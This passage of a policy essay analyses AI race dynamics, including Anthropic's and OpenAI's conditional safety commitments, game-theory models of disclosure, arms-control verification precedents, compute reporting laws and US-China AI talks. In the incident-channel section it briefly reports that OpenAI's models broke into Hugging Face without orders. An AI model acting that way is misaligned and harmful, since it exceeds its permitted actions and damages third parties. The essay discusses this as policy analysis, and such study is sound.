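| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it can |
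| A competitor is close and careless | No promise to delay |
| Too little to tell | No promise to delay |

Not knowing how close rivals are therefore has the same effect on Anthropic's promises as knowing that a careless rival is close behind. Such ignorance will be common, because clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model would have to cover every serious competitor's unreleased systems, including those in China. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies, and will then have to use its best judgment.

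Anthropic's promise to wait applies only if it has clear evidence of a lead. This resembles the case in Armstrong and colleagues' model where a leader takes every precaution only if it can see its lead. Two developers could both have such a rule while one was well ahead, and neither would have to wait if the leader lacked clear evidence of its lead. If Anthropic doesn't know how far along its rivals are, a rival's disclosure can only add to what it has promised to do. But if it already has clear evidence of a lead, news that a rival is catching up releases it from its promise.

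A developer that has not promised to delay does not necessarily plan to rush. Anthropic (2026) clarified in its April notes on version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and added in the July text that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix leaves out. However, outsiders cannot tell in advance when it would pause.

To explain the change, Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it adds that this has not happened yet. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Kaplan's remark assumes that competitors are moving fast, so Anthropic seems to have been reacting more to progress it could see than to fear of hidden progress.

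There are other explanations too. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because admitting it would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A company that wants to keep developing also benefits from a rule that binds it only when it has clear evidence. The appendix is good evidence of what Anthropic is willing to promise, but Anthropic's motives are harder to establish.

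In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust the requirements in its equivalent rules, the Preparedness Framework, if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, said publicly that it was making an adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

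The clause applies only if a rival releases a model, which OpenAI can see and test. A rumour that a rival has a powerful model in its laboratory isn't enough. When a rival keeps its progress secret, Anthropic makes no promise to delay, but OpenAI's normal requirements still apply, even if OpenAI assumes the worst about that rival.

The danger here, as in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, comes from seeing a rival's carelessness. Once one developer releases a risky system with weak safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own safeguards toward that developer's level, and a third company with a similar rule can do the same. OpenAI must stay more protective than that developer, which slows this process but doesn't stop it, because companies can still move toward the level of the least careful one. OpenAI must also announce any adjustment, so other companies would at least not have to guess whether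 it had changed its conduct.

The clause may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came near a critical level of hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, but still judged it under the existing framework.

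### Holding back with close rivals in view

OpenAI has also slowed down while it could see that competitors were close. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it has paused some internal training, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and introduced requirements that slow its releases. By then Google and Anthropic had strong competing models on the market, and Microsoft was claiming to have caught up with one of OpenAI's base models.

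The simplest explanation for OpenAI's restraint is its own models' attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI says its stricter rules began with that attack, from which it learned something alarming about its own safety margin but nothing about its rivals. Public anger, the threat of regulation and calls that autumn for the leading companies to slow down together probably also contributed. OpenAI may also have found it easier to hold back because it believed it was still ahead.

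The pause counts against the idea that a developer in a close race will always cut safety. It doesn't show that knowing about close rivals is harmless, since OpenAI might have held back for longer if it had thought it had no competition. The size of the sacrifice matters too. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of compute. By OpenAI's own figures, its compute roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, and at that rate it grows by 20% in about nine weeks. If most precautions set a developer back that little, it gains little by dropping them, even when it knows that a rival is just as advanced. A pause of several months is a much larger sacrifice, and OpenAI has not said how long it would wait if a rival pulled ahead during the pause.

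## Whether disclosure can reassure a rival without helping it

A developer that has slowed down could prove it by letting its rivals inspect its work. Such inspections are rare in both AI and military affairs, even when both sides would gain from knowing that the other was holding back. The main obstacle is that an inspector who sees enough to confirm a promise usually also sees things that would help a competitor or an attacker.

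### Why silence ought to end by itself

Economic theory at first suggests that secrecy should collapse on its own. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, buyers will take silence as a sign of poor quality, so every seller except the worst does better by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling.

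Suppose a company's capability is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and investors value the company at their best estimate of that number. If every company is silent, investors value each at 2.5, so companies at levels 3 and 4 gain by proving their level. Investors then know that a silent company is at level 1 or 2 and value it at 1.5, so companies at level 2 disclose as well. Only companies at level 1 stay silent, so investors can infer that a silent company is at level 1.

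*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) describes the same logic for states, with an example from the American Civil War. In September 1862, Confederate officers claimed to have an overwhelming force and demanded the surrender of a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, suspected a bluff and asked to see the force. A Confederate general rode along the lines with Wilder, who counted the guns and then surrendered.

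The Confederates gave up almost nothing by showing Wilder the guns, but disclosure is often expensive. If proof costs 0.8 in the example above, companies at levels 3 and 4 still disclose, but a company at level 2 stays silent because it gets 1.5 that way and only 1.2 after paying for proof. If proof costs 1.6, even a company at level 4 is better off silent.

Unravelling also depends on everyone wanting to look strong. In a race, the leader may fear that proof of its lead will make rivals speed up, while the laggard fears that proof of its weakness will drive away investors. Suppose a company does best when rivals think it is average, and its payoff is (*m* − 1)(4 − *m*), where *m* is the rivals' average estimate of its level.

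| Company's level | Payoff from proving it, if strength always pays | Payoff from proving it, if both extremes are risky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Any level, if all are silent | 2.5 | 2.25 |

In the last column, a company does better at every level by staying silent than by offering proof. Rivals cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding a lead or a weakness, so its silence doesn't count against it. Companies could still choose to disclose if rivals assumed the worst about any company that stayed silent, so the result depends partly on what rivals expect.

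Finally, some secrets are useful only while they stay secret. Lindsey gives the example of the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943. The Allies had no realistic alternative target, but they persuaded German commanders that an army was ready to attack Greece, and Germany moved forces away from Sicily. A strong side with a good plan has the same reason to hide it. Lindsey shows that both strong and weak states may therefore keep quiet, and sometimes go to war, even when they could prove the truth with no effort. Similarly, a secret training method gives less of an advantage once rivals learn it and copy it, and an AI system's ability to break into a particular kind of software is less useful once the owners learn of the flaws and repair them.

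### When proving compliance exposes too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain arms races, because a state can invite inspectors to show that it isn't cheating. They attribute the races to a trade-off between transparency and security, in which inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the inspected state.

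In their model, one state may secretly build weapons. The other can offer a deal, or respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building weapons itself. The first state can open itself to inspection, which makes cheating easier to detect but may also improve the other state's prospects in a conflict.

The arming state will keep a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

where τ is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *k* is its cost, and δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one. *S* is the value that the deal saves by avoiding conflict. *G* is how much better off the state would be with new weapons than if the other side caught and punished it. The left side is therefore the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

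The deal must also be safe for the state being inspected. If inspections reveal too much, the inspecting state would do better to use the information to attack.

Suppose a lasting peace is worth 10 in total to the two states. In a war today, the inspecting state would get 5.7 and the arming state 2.8, and the fighting would destroy the rest. If the arming state built its new weapons first, it would get 7.5 and leave its rival with 1. Each attempt to arm lowers the arming state's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success, and δ is 0.9. Without a deal, the inspecting state attacks at once.

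The next table shows when a deal is possible, assuming that the inspecting state can detect nothing without inspections and that its military gain from them equals the other state's loss.

| Military gain to the inspecting state for each 10 percentage points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Highest detection that is still safe | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 100% | Yes |
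| 0.05 | 48% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 66% | 34% | No |

In the first row, inspectors learn only whether the state is complying. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the states can choose inspections good enough to deter cheating and no state loses by allowing them. In the last row, inspections that good would reveal about twice as much as the inspected state can safely show.

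Their main case is Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 American invasion. Iraq had ended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but also for guarding Saddam, whom the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

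Senior American officials took Iraq's refusal as evidence of hidden weapons, much as investors take silence as evidence of weakness in the unravelling argument. Iraq was mostly hiding Saddam's security arrangements. Another common explanation is that he wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, but Coe and Vaynman, citing the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, say no evidence supports this. They also claim that full inspections would have prevented the war. This is harder to accept, because the United States was already trying to remove Saddam and might not have been satisfied by a deal about weapons.

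The trade-off also helps explain which arms the great powers limited between the world wars. They agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, so nobody needed inspections. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, because a country could quickly train conscripts and convert civilian aircraft factories to military production. France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany was complying. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its own stocks of war material were. It feared exposing this weakness to an enemy and also to France, which might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to protect it.

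Better inspection methods can make it easier to reassure a rival without helping it. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors checking a ban on medium-range missiles be allowed to visit any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised they couldn't accept this either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen secret American technology. The two countries' 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At a Soviet factory that also made permitted missiles, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the United States judged that it would catch enough of them.

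### Keeping a rival guessing on purpose

In Coe and Vaynman's model, states use secrecy to protect what they already have. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, argue that states also create uncertainty deliberately. In their models, two states begin with no secrets, invest in military strength and then bargain over a dispute. Across a large class of these models, each state has a reason to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

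We can work out why using a simpler game from Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*. Two states dispute a prize worth 1, and each can secretly arm before making its demand. If the demands add up to more than 1, the states fight. Suppose arming lowers a state's payoff by 0.09, war shrinks the prize to 0.8, and an armed state beats an unarmed one 80% of the time.

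If both states were certain to arm, they would split the prize evenly. Each would then be tempted to save the 0.09 cost of arming by secretly not doing it, since its rival would settle for half anyway. If both were certain not to arm, a state that secretly armed could expect 0.64 from a war, or 0.55 after paying for its weapons, which is better than half. So neither state's choice can be predictable in equilibrium. In the most peaceful equilibrium of this example, each arms half the time, and they fight whenever both have armed, which is 25% of the time.

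If each state could see whether the other had armed, both would arm, split the prize and never fight. There would be twice as much arming as under secrecy, and each state would end up with 0.41 instead of an average of 0.43, so neither has much reason to ask for openness here.

An AI race may work similarly if governments can secretly decide whether to fund a crash programme. Visibility might then make a sudden confrontation less likely but reduce safety in another way by leading both governments to fund crash programmes. The comparison is loose because the states in this game choose whether to fight, while an AI disaster could happen without anyone choosing it.

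Meirowitz and colleagues also find that, for some parameter values, direct talks raise the overall chance of war. Talks make it easier for two armed states to settle a dispute, which makes arming less risky and therefore more attractive. A mediator who tries only to settle the dispute at hand can avoid this problem.

### Inspection flights

Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and photograph each other's territory from the air. The proposal, known as Open Skies, would have revealed far more about the closed Soviet Union than about the United States. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes it as an intelligence windfall for the Americans at a time when Soviet security depended on hiding relative weakness. Khrushchev rejected it, and soon began exaggerating Soviet missile strength.

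In 1992, members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002. Each country had to accept a certain number of unarmed flights over any part of its territory, and every member could obtain the photographs. The treaty limited the cameras' resolution to a level that could distinguish a tank from a truck. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the country being observed could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft.

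Treaty members flew more than 1,500 missions. The flights gave smaller countries without spy satellites their own evidence about their neighbours, and gave everyone photographs they could discuss openly. But the treaty became possible partly because its flights would reveal much less than Eisenhower's would have, since by 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed and satellites had been photographing both superpowers for three decades.

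The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. HCSS (2024), a Dutch research centre, lists this and the earlier US withdrawal from the 1987 missile treaty as blows to arms control. Russia left Open Skies in 2021. The remaining members kept the treaty, but it no longer covers the two rivals that had inspired it.

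### Notice of military exercises

The Stockholm agreement of 1986 is a clearer example of a confidence-building measure, a limited step meant to show a rival that nobody is threatening or cheating it. It addressed the fear that a large military exercise might be cover for an invasion, as Warsaw Pact exercises had been before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. The 35 participating states agreed to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, publish yearly calendars, and invite observers to the largest exercises.

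A state that doubted an announcement could demand an inspection, and the host could not refuse. American inspectors visited an exercise near Minsk in 1987, under the first agreement in which the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections on its own soil. They learned how many troops were there and what the troops were doing, which was enough to tell an exercise from preparations for war, without learning how Soviet weapons worked or what was in Soviet war plans.

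It is hard to say how much the Stockholm rules calmed anyone, because Mikhail Gorbachev was improving relations with the West at the same time. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, summarised by New Books Network in *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that domestic political change can make arms control possible, so the agreement may be as much a result of better relations as a cause of them.

In February 2022 Ukraine used a later version of the rules to demand an explanation of the Russian troops near its border. Russia did not provide one, which was informative but did not stop the invasion.

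### Counting warheads without seeing them

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year, they told each other how many missiles, bombers and launchers they had and where these were based. They also notified each other when they moved or destroyed these weapons.

Each side could check the figures with up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile, and the host opened its nose so they could count the warheads. The host could cover the warheads first, so the inspectors learned the number without seeing the design. The two sides carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020.

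For about a decade, each government therefore knew roughly how many long-range warheads the other had ready to use, with much better evidence than American analysts had in 1960. The treaty didn't cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, and it could not settle other disputes. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that he said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that the data exchanges stopped too, although both sides said they were still keeping to the limits.

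New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not accept. American officials want a treaty that includes China, whose arsenal is growing quickly, but China has refused. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports the Kremlin spokesman's call for talks in September, and he was still calling for them in late October. In November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from a Russian state outlet, but this is still far from a treaty with inspections.

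The American objection to renewing New START would also apply to AI. Two rivals who prove their restraint to each other may not be reassured if a third is catching up in secret. For example, American companies that exchanged information might not be reassured if they feared a Chinese developer more than each other.

### Totals, methods and targets

The covers on the warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design. An AI developer could similarly disclose how much compute it used for training without explaining how it trained the model. A rival would learn something about how far along the developer is and how fast it is moving, but not how to copy its work.

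Even so, a compute total can reveal more when a developer publishes it with a result. Suleyman's claim that Microsoft matched OpenAI with a quarter of the compute gives competitors reason to look for similar savings, even though it doesn't describe Microsoft's methods. OpenAI's log-perplexity graph would have helped rivals more if it had also shown how much compute each model took.

Compute is also easier to check than capability or safety. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, and that no comparable method can reliably detect an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happens. Inspectors can measure chips and electricity, so checking a claim about compute is closer to checking a claim about missiles. But a developer could comply with a limit on compute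 and still have a dangerous model that it cannot control.

Inspecting a data centre shows a rival where to attack, a problem that counting warheads largely avoided. New START required both sides to say where their missiles were based, but satellites could already see the silos, and each side had submarines that the other couldn't find at sea. A country that relies on a few enormous data centres has no such hidden reserve. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger makes a related point about nuclear weapons, that monitoring is harder to combine with security when forces are relatively small.

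The addresses of the largest data centres are already public, so disclosing them gives away little. Inspectors who go inside could learn much more, including how power reaches the building, which parts would be hard to replace and how guards protect it. A government that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive lead could use that information for sabotage. Like Saddam's palaces, a data centre may also contain secrets unrelated to the promise under inspection. For instance, an inspector checking SpaceXAI's training might see the work of the competitors that rent capacity at the same sites.

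*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspections expose less. This would make inspections easier to accept, but would also make AI sites easier to identify and attack.

Cryptography might eventually make it possible to reassure AI rivals without helping them, as the factory sensor did with missiles. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer might prove that it had followed a rule without showing its model. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that one family of such proofs does not yet hide a model's architecture, or basic design, which developers often treat as highly sensitive.

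Sharing safety methods may be less risky than sharing evidence of progress. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries were safer if neither had an accident, and Bucknall and colleagues explain that the United States could share the designs because early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

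Some AI safety methods are harder to separate from capability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training on human feedback, which makes models both better behaved and more useful. They conclude that rivals could more safely cooperate on verification methods and shared safety protocols.

Developers can share their safety methods more easily than their safety margins. Rivals would most like to know whether a developer can contain its strongest models, but a detailed account of its defences would also help anyone trying to steal those models. Weak defences increase both the developer's reason to hide them and its rivals' reason to want to know.

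## Which disclosures of compute and progress could build confidence

A developer that wants to reassure its rivals could disclose how much compute it has, when it is about to start a large training run, how its unreleased models score on tests, what its safety work has found, or that it has paused. Rivals would learn something different about its position, conduct or intent from each disclosure, and each has different drawbacks.

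| Disclosure | What rivals learn | How they could check it | How long it stays accurate | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Position, but only loosely | Chip sales, power supply, satellite images, inspections | A few months | Little, if the sites are already public |
| Notice of a large training run | Conduct | Records of chip use, or inspectors on site | Until the run ends | Roughly when to expect a new model |
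| Scores of unreleased models | Position, fairly closely | Outside testers with access to the models | Weeks or months | Who is ahead, and whether new methods are working |
| Safety findings | How dangerous the technology is, and a little about intent | Repeating the tests on similar models | Longest, since similar models often share flaws | Weaknesses that an attacker could use |
| The fact of a pause | Conduct, and intent if the pause is costly | Records of chip use, or evaluators inside the company | Until the developer restarts | A chance for rivals to overtake |

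The argument for secrecy applies mainly to test scores. Two developers who learn that their unreleased models are equally capable are like the tied teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which cut the most corners on safety. Disclosing total compute raises the same worry, but less so, because compute is a poor guide to who is ahead. Notices and pauses show how a developer is behaving, so the argument for openness applies to them. They work best between rivals in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate if the other does, since a rival that hopes to dominate would treat news of a pause as an opportunity.

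A promise to announce every large training run is more useful than any single announcement because, if developers keep it, a rival that hears nothing can infer that nobody has started one. This inference is less reliable when an unannounced run is less likely to be caught, which is why the Stockholm rules on military exercises combined notice with compulsory inspections.

Developers could also have an outside tester report only whether a model has crossed an agreed danger threshold, not its full score. Two developers below the threshold would learn that neither has crossed it, but not which is closer. Once one crosses it, however, the other would know that it is behind.

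Safety findings are the easiest disclosure for both sides of the argument to accept, because they need not show who is ahead. They can also change whether rivals want to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race whenever the danger is low, so good evidence of danger could encourage restraint, and evidence that the technology is safer than people feared could encourage racing. Rivals may also distrust alarming results, because saying a model is too dangerous to release may make it seem very good to investors.

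### Why compute is a loose guide to progress

Disclosure proposals focus most on compute because inspectors can measure it. But two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it. At the time, OpenAI was gaining more from extra post-training of a smaller model than from a bigger pretraining run. A rival who ranked the two models by training compute would have wrongly put GPT-4.5 ahead.

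Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. In December 2025 Epoch AI reported that estimates of this rate still differed widely. After two years at the slowest rate in the 2024 range, a developer could match an old model with about a third of the original compute. At the fastest rate, it would need only a twenty-eighth. A rival that knew a developer's compute exactly but had not seen its methods for two years could therefore misjudge its progress by a large factor.

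Compute figures also go out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it grows by half in three months, so by the time the next report comes out, actual compute can be 1.5 times the last quarterly figure or five times the last yearly one. Rivals can adjust for the usual growth, but then they will misjudge a developer that departs from it. If a developer stopped expanding just after a quarterly report, a rival that assumed steady growth would overestimate the size of that developer's training runs by about 50% by the next report.

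Even a confirmed cut in research compute may be only mildly reassuring. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, and each company's stock of chips doubles every six months. A company that cut the share of its compute spent on research from 50% to 25% would therefore complete this period in about 22 months instead of 18. These assumptions are illustrative, but any developer whose chip fleet is growing quickly can move a large share of it away from research and still speed up.

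Fixed thresholds also become less useful as developers' chip fleets grow, because a duty to announce runs above a fixed size gives rivals less warning and covers more runs that nobody is worried about. European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if a developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and California's law on the most advanced models starts at 10^26. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If OpenAI could put all of its estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents from the end of 2025 to work on one run, at a third of their top speed, it would pass the European threshold in about five hours and the Californian one in about two days. No developer could really do this, because its chips are spread across many sites and many are serving customers.

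### What developers already report, and who sees it

Several laws already require AI developers to disclose information about their most advanced models, but most of the information relevant to a race goes only to regulators.

| Measure | What developers disclose | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Notice that a model has passed 10^25 operations or will do so; training compute on request | The European Commission. The public gets a list of models that pose a systemic risk |
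| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | The public |
| | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use; serious incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety plans | The public |
| | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | State officials |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Safety controls, for audit | Auditors |

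The European duty comes closer than any other rule in force to requiring notice of a large training run. A company must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate chips to big runs well in advance, so they should usually know before training ends that a model will pass. In principle, the Commission could therefore learn who is training what. But the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe and largely leaves out models used only for a company's own research. The Commission also has to keep trade secrets confidential.

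California's law comes closer to covering hidden progress. It requires some developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model above the 10^26 threshold. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so rivals cannot read them. The summaries describe risk rather than progress, but a regulator who learned that a company's internal model had become much more dangerous could guess that it had also become more capable.

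Quarterly reports may be too infrequent when progress is fastest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models companies that, at full speed, take about 15 months to get halfway from automated engineering to superhuman science and only about three months to get the rest of the way. Those last three months account for three-quarters of the hazard. If real progress accelerates like this, a company could go through nearly all of the most dangerous stretch between two reports.

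The United States briefly had a broader reporting requirement under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Companies had to tell the federal government about ongoing or planned training of models using more than 10^26 operations, and about the location and size of large computing clusters. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

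The White House Accord does not replace that duty, because its four layers of safety controls and audits come with no penalties for companies that break their promises. The audits could still make individual models safer. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that raising every company's share of compute for safety research from 5% to 25% reduces the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, because companies still gain as much from going faster.

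Rivals do not always need to see the data. Most people pay their taxes without reading their neighbours' returns because they expect the authorities to catch and punish cheats. Reports to a regulator could reassure AI developers in the same way if the regulator enforced a common pace. None of these measures does so, and a company therefore cannot infer from a regulator's silence whether its competitors are racing. A state regulator in California also cannot monitor a Chinese company that does no business there.

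### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could see more than a regulator who receives summaries. In September 2026 Amodei proposed such embedded evaluators, as well as coordination between companies on the pace of development and cooperation between countries. The Indian news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had unilaterally committed to the first step, embedded evaluators, and that Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same.

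An embedded evaluator could monitor a company's internal capabilities before release, which would shorten the detection lag that makes restraint hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. How much this reassures rivals depends on what the evaluator is allowed to tell them. Rivals learn little if the evaluator reports only to the company's board, but an evaluator who can announce that the company is keeping to a promised pause gives them useful evidence without revealing the company's methods or scores.

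Such an announcement could also affect Anthropic's own safety rules, because the company has promised more restraint if it has strong evidence that its competitors are being careful. Evaluators working to the same standard inside each of the leading companies could provide some of that evidence, but not about a company that refused to admit them.

Embedded evaluators would also face the conflict of interest that accountants face when a client pays for its own audit. They depend on their host for access and may hesitate to risk losing it. They may also learn the secrets of several competitors, which would make them a target for spies and lead every host to see them as a risk. A company could restrict them to certain projects, so rivals would also want to know what the evaluators were unable to see.

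Fudenberg and Koh describe an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which more than 1,300 computer scientists ask the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of advanced AI development. This is a more modest request than an immediate pause. Its premise is that governments do not yet have the tools to hold one another to a slower pace.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to tell each other

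The United States and China held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first within the trade talks, but Bucknall and colleagues mention an earlier one in Geneva in May 2024, and an agreement between the two governments that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

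After President Xi's visit to Washington in the same month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ even on the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council calls it the AI Dialogue.

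The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports on a 10 November speech by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted to prevent misunderstanding between them. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reports that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round. None of these accounts mentions an exchange of data on compute, training runs or the capabilities of unreleased models. The dialogue therefore covers safety findings and accidents, but not the disclosures that would show whether either country was racing.

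The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, so that neither would mistake an accident for an attack. AI creates a similar problem. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without orders, and if they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the American government was behind it. A prompt explanation might calm them, especially if they had some way to check it.

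Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. Xi's remarks, as relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), call for AI to stay under human control but do not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement is therefore a statement of intent, and either side could break it without the other noticing.

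In the same week, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. The rule may slow Chinese developers, but it may also make them harder to monitor, because a company that rents out Nvidia chips knows who its customers are and how many chips they use. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as China tried to build its own. He thought that effort was probably many years behind. If Chinese developers rely more on domestic chips, American estimates based on Nvidia's sales will miss a growing share of their compute.

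China has less reason than the United States to disclose its total compute, since the figure would probably confirm that it is behind and show how well the export controls are working. American officials might also hesitate to disclose the size of their lead. Bessent argued in November that American companies need to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models, which suggests that he does not want the two countries to slow down together.

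The requirements developers must meet before release may be an easier subject. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes them as the dialogue's next topic in an opinion article, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). The two governments could compare pre-release tests without revealing whose models did better on them. Their experts would also learn how the other country defines an unacceptable risk, which they would need to know before agreeing on when to stop. But some tests are too sensitive to share. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model can help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which can involve information that governments keep secret for reasons unrelated to AI.

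### Checking claims between governments

Rivals can work out how to check an agreement before they sign or ratify it. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether their instruments could verify a limit on the size of tests. Bucknall and colleagues cite this Joint Verification Experiment as a case where cooperation on methods helped arms control. In 1990 the two countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974.

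The United States and China could try something similar with AI, for instance by testing monitoring equipment in a data centre that trained only an openly available model. Neither would have to reveal any secrets. A failed test would also be useful, because both governments would learn what they could not yet rely on.

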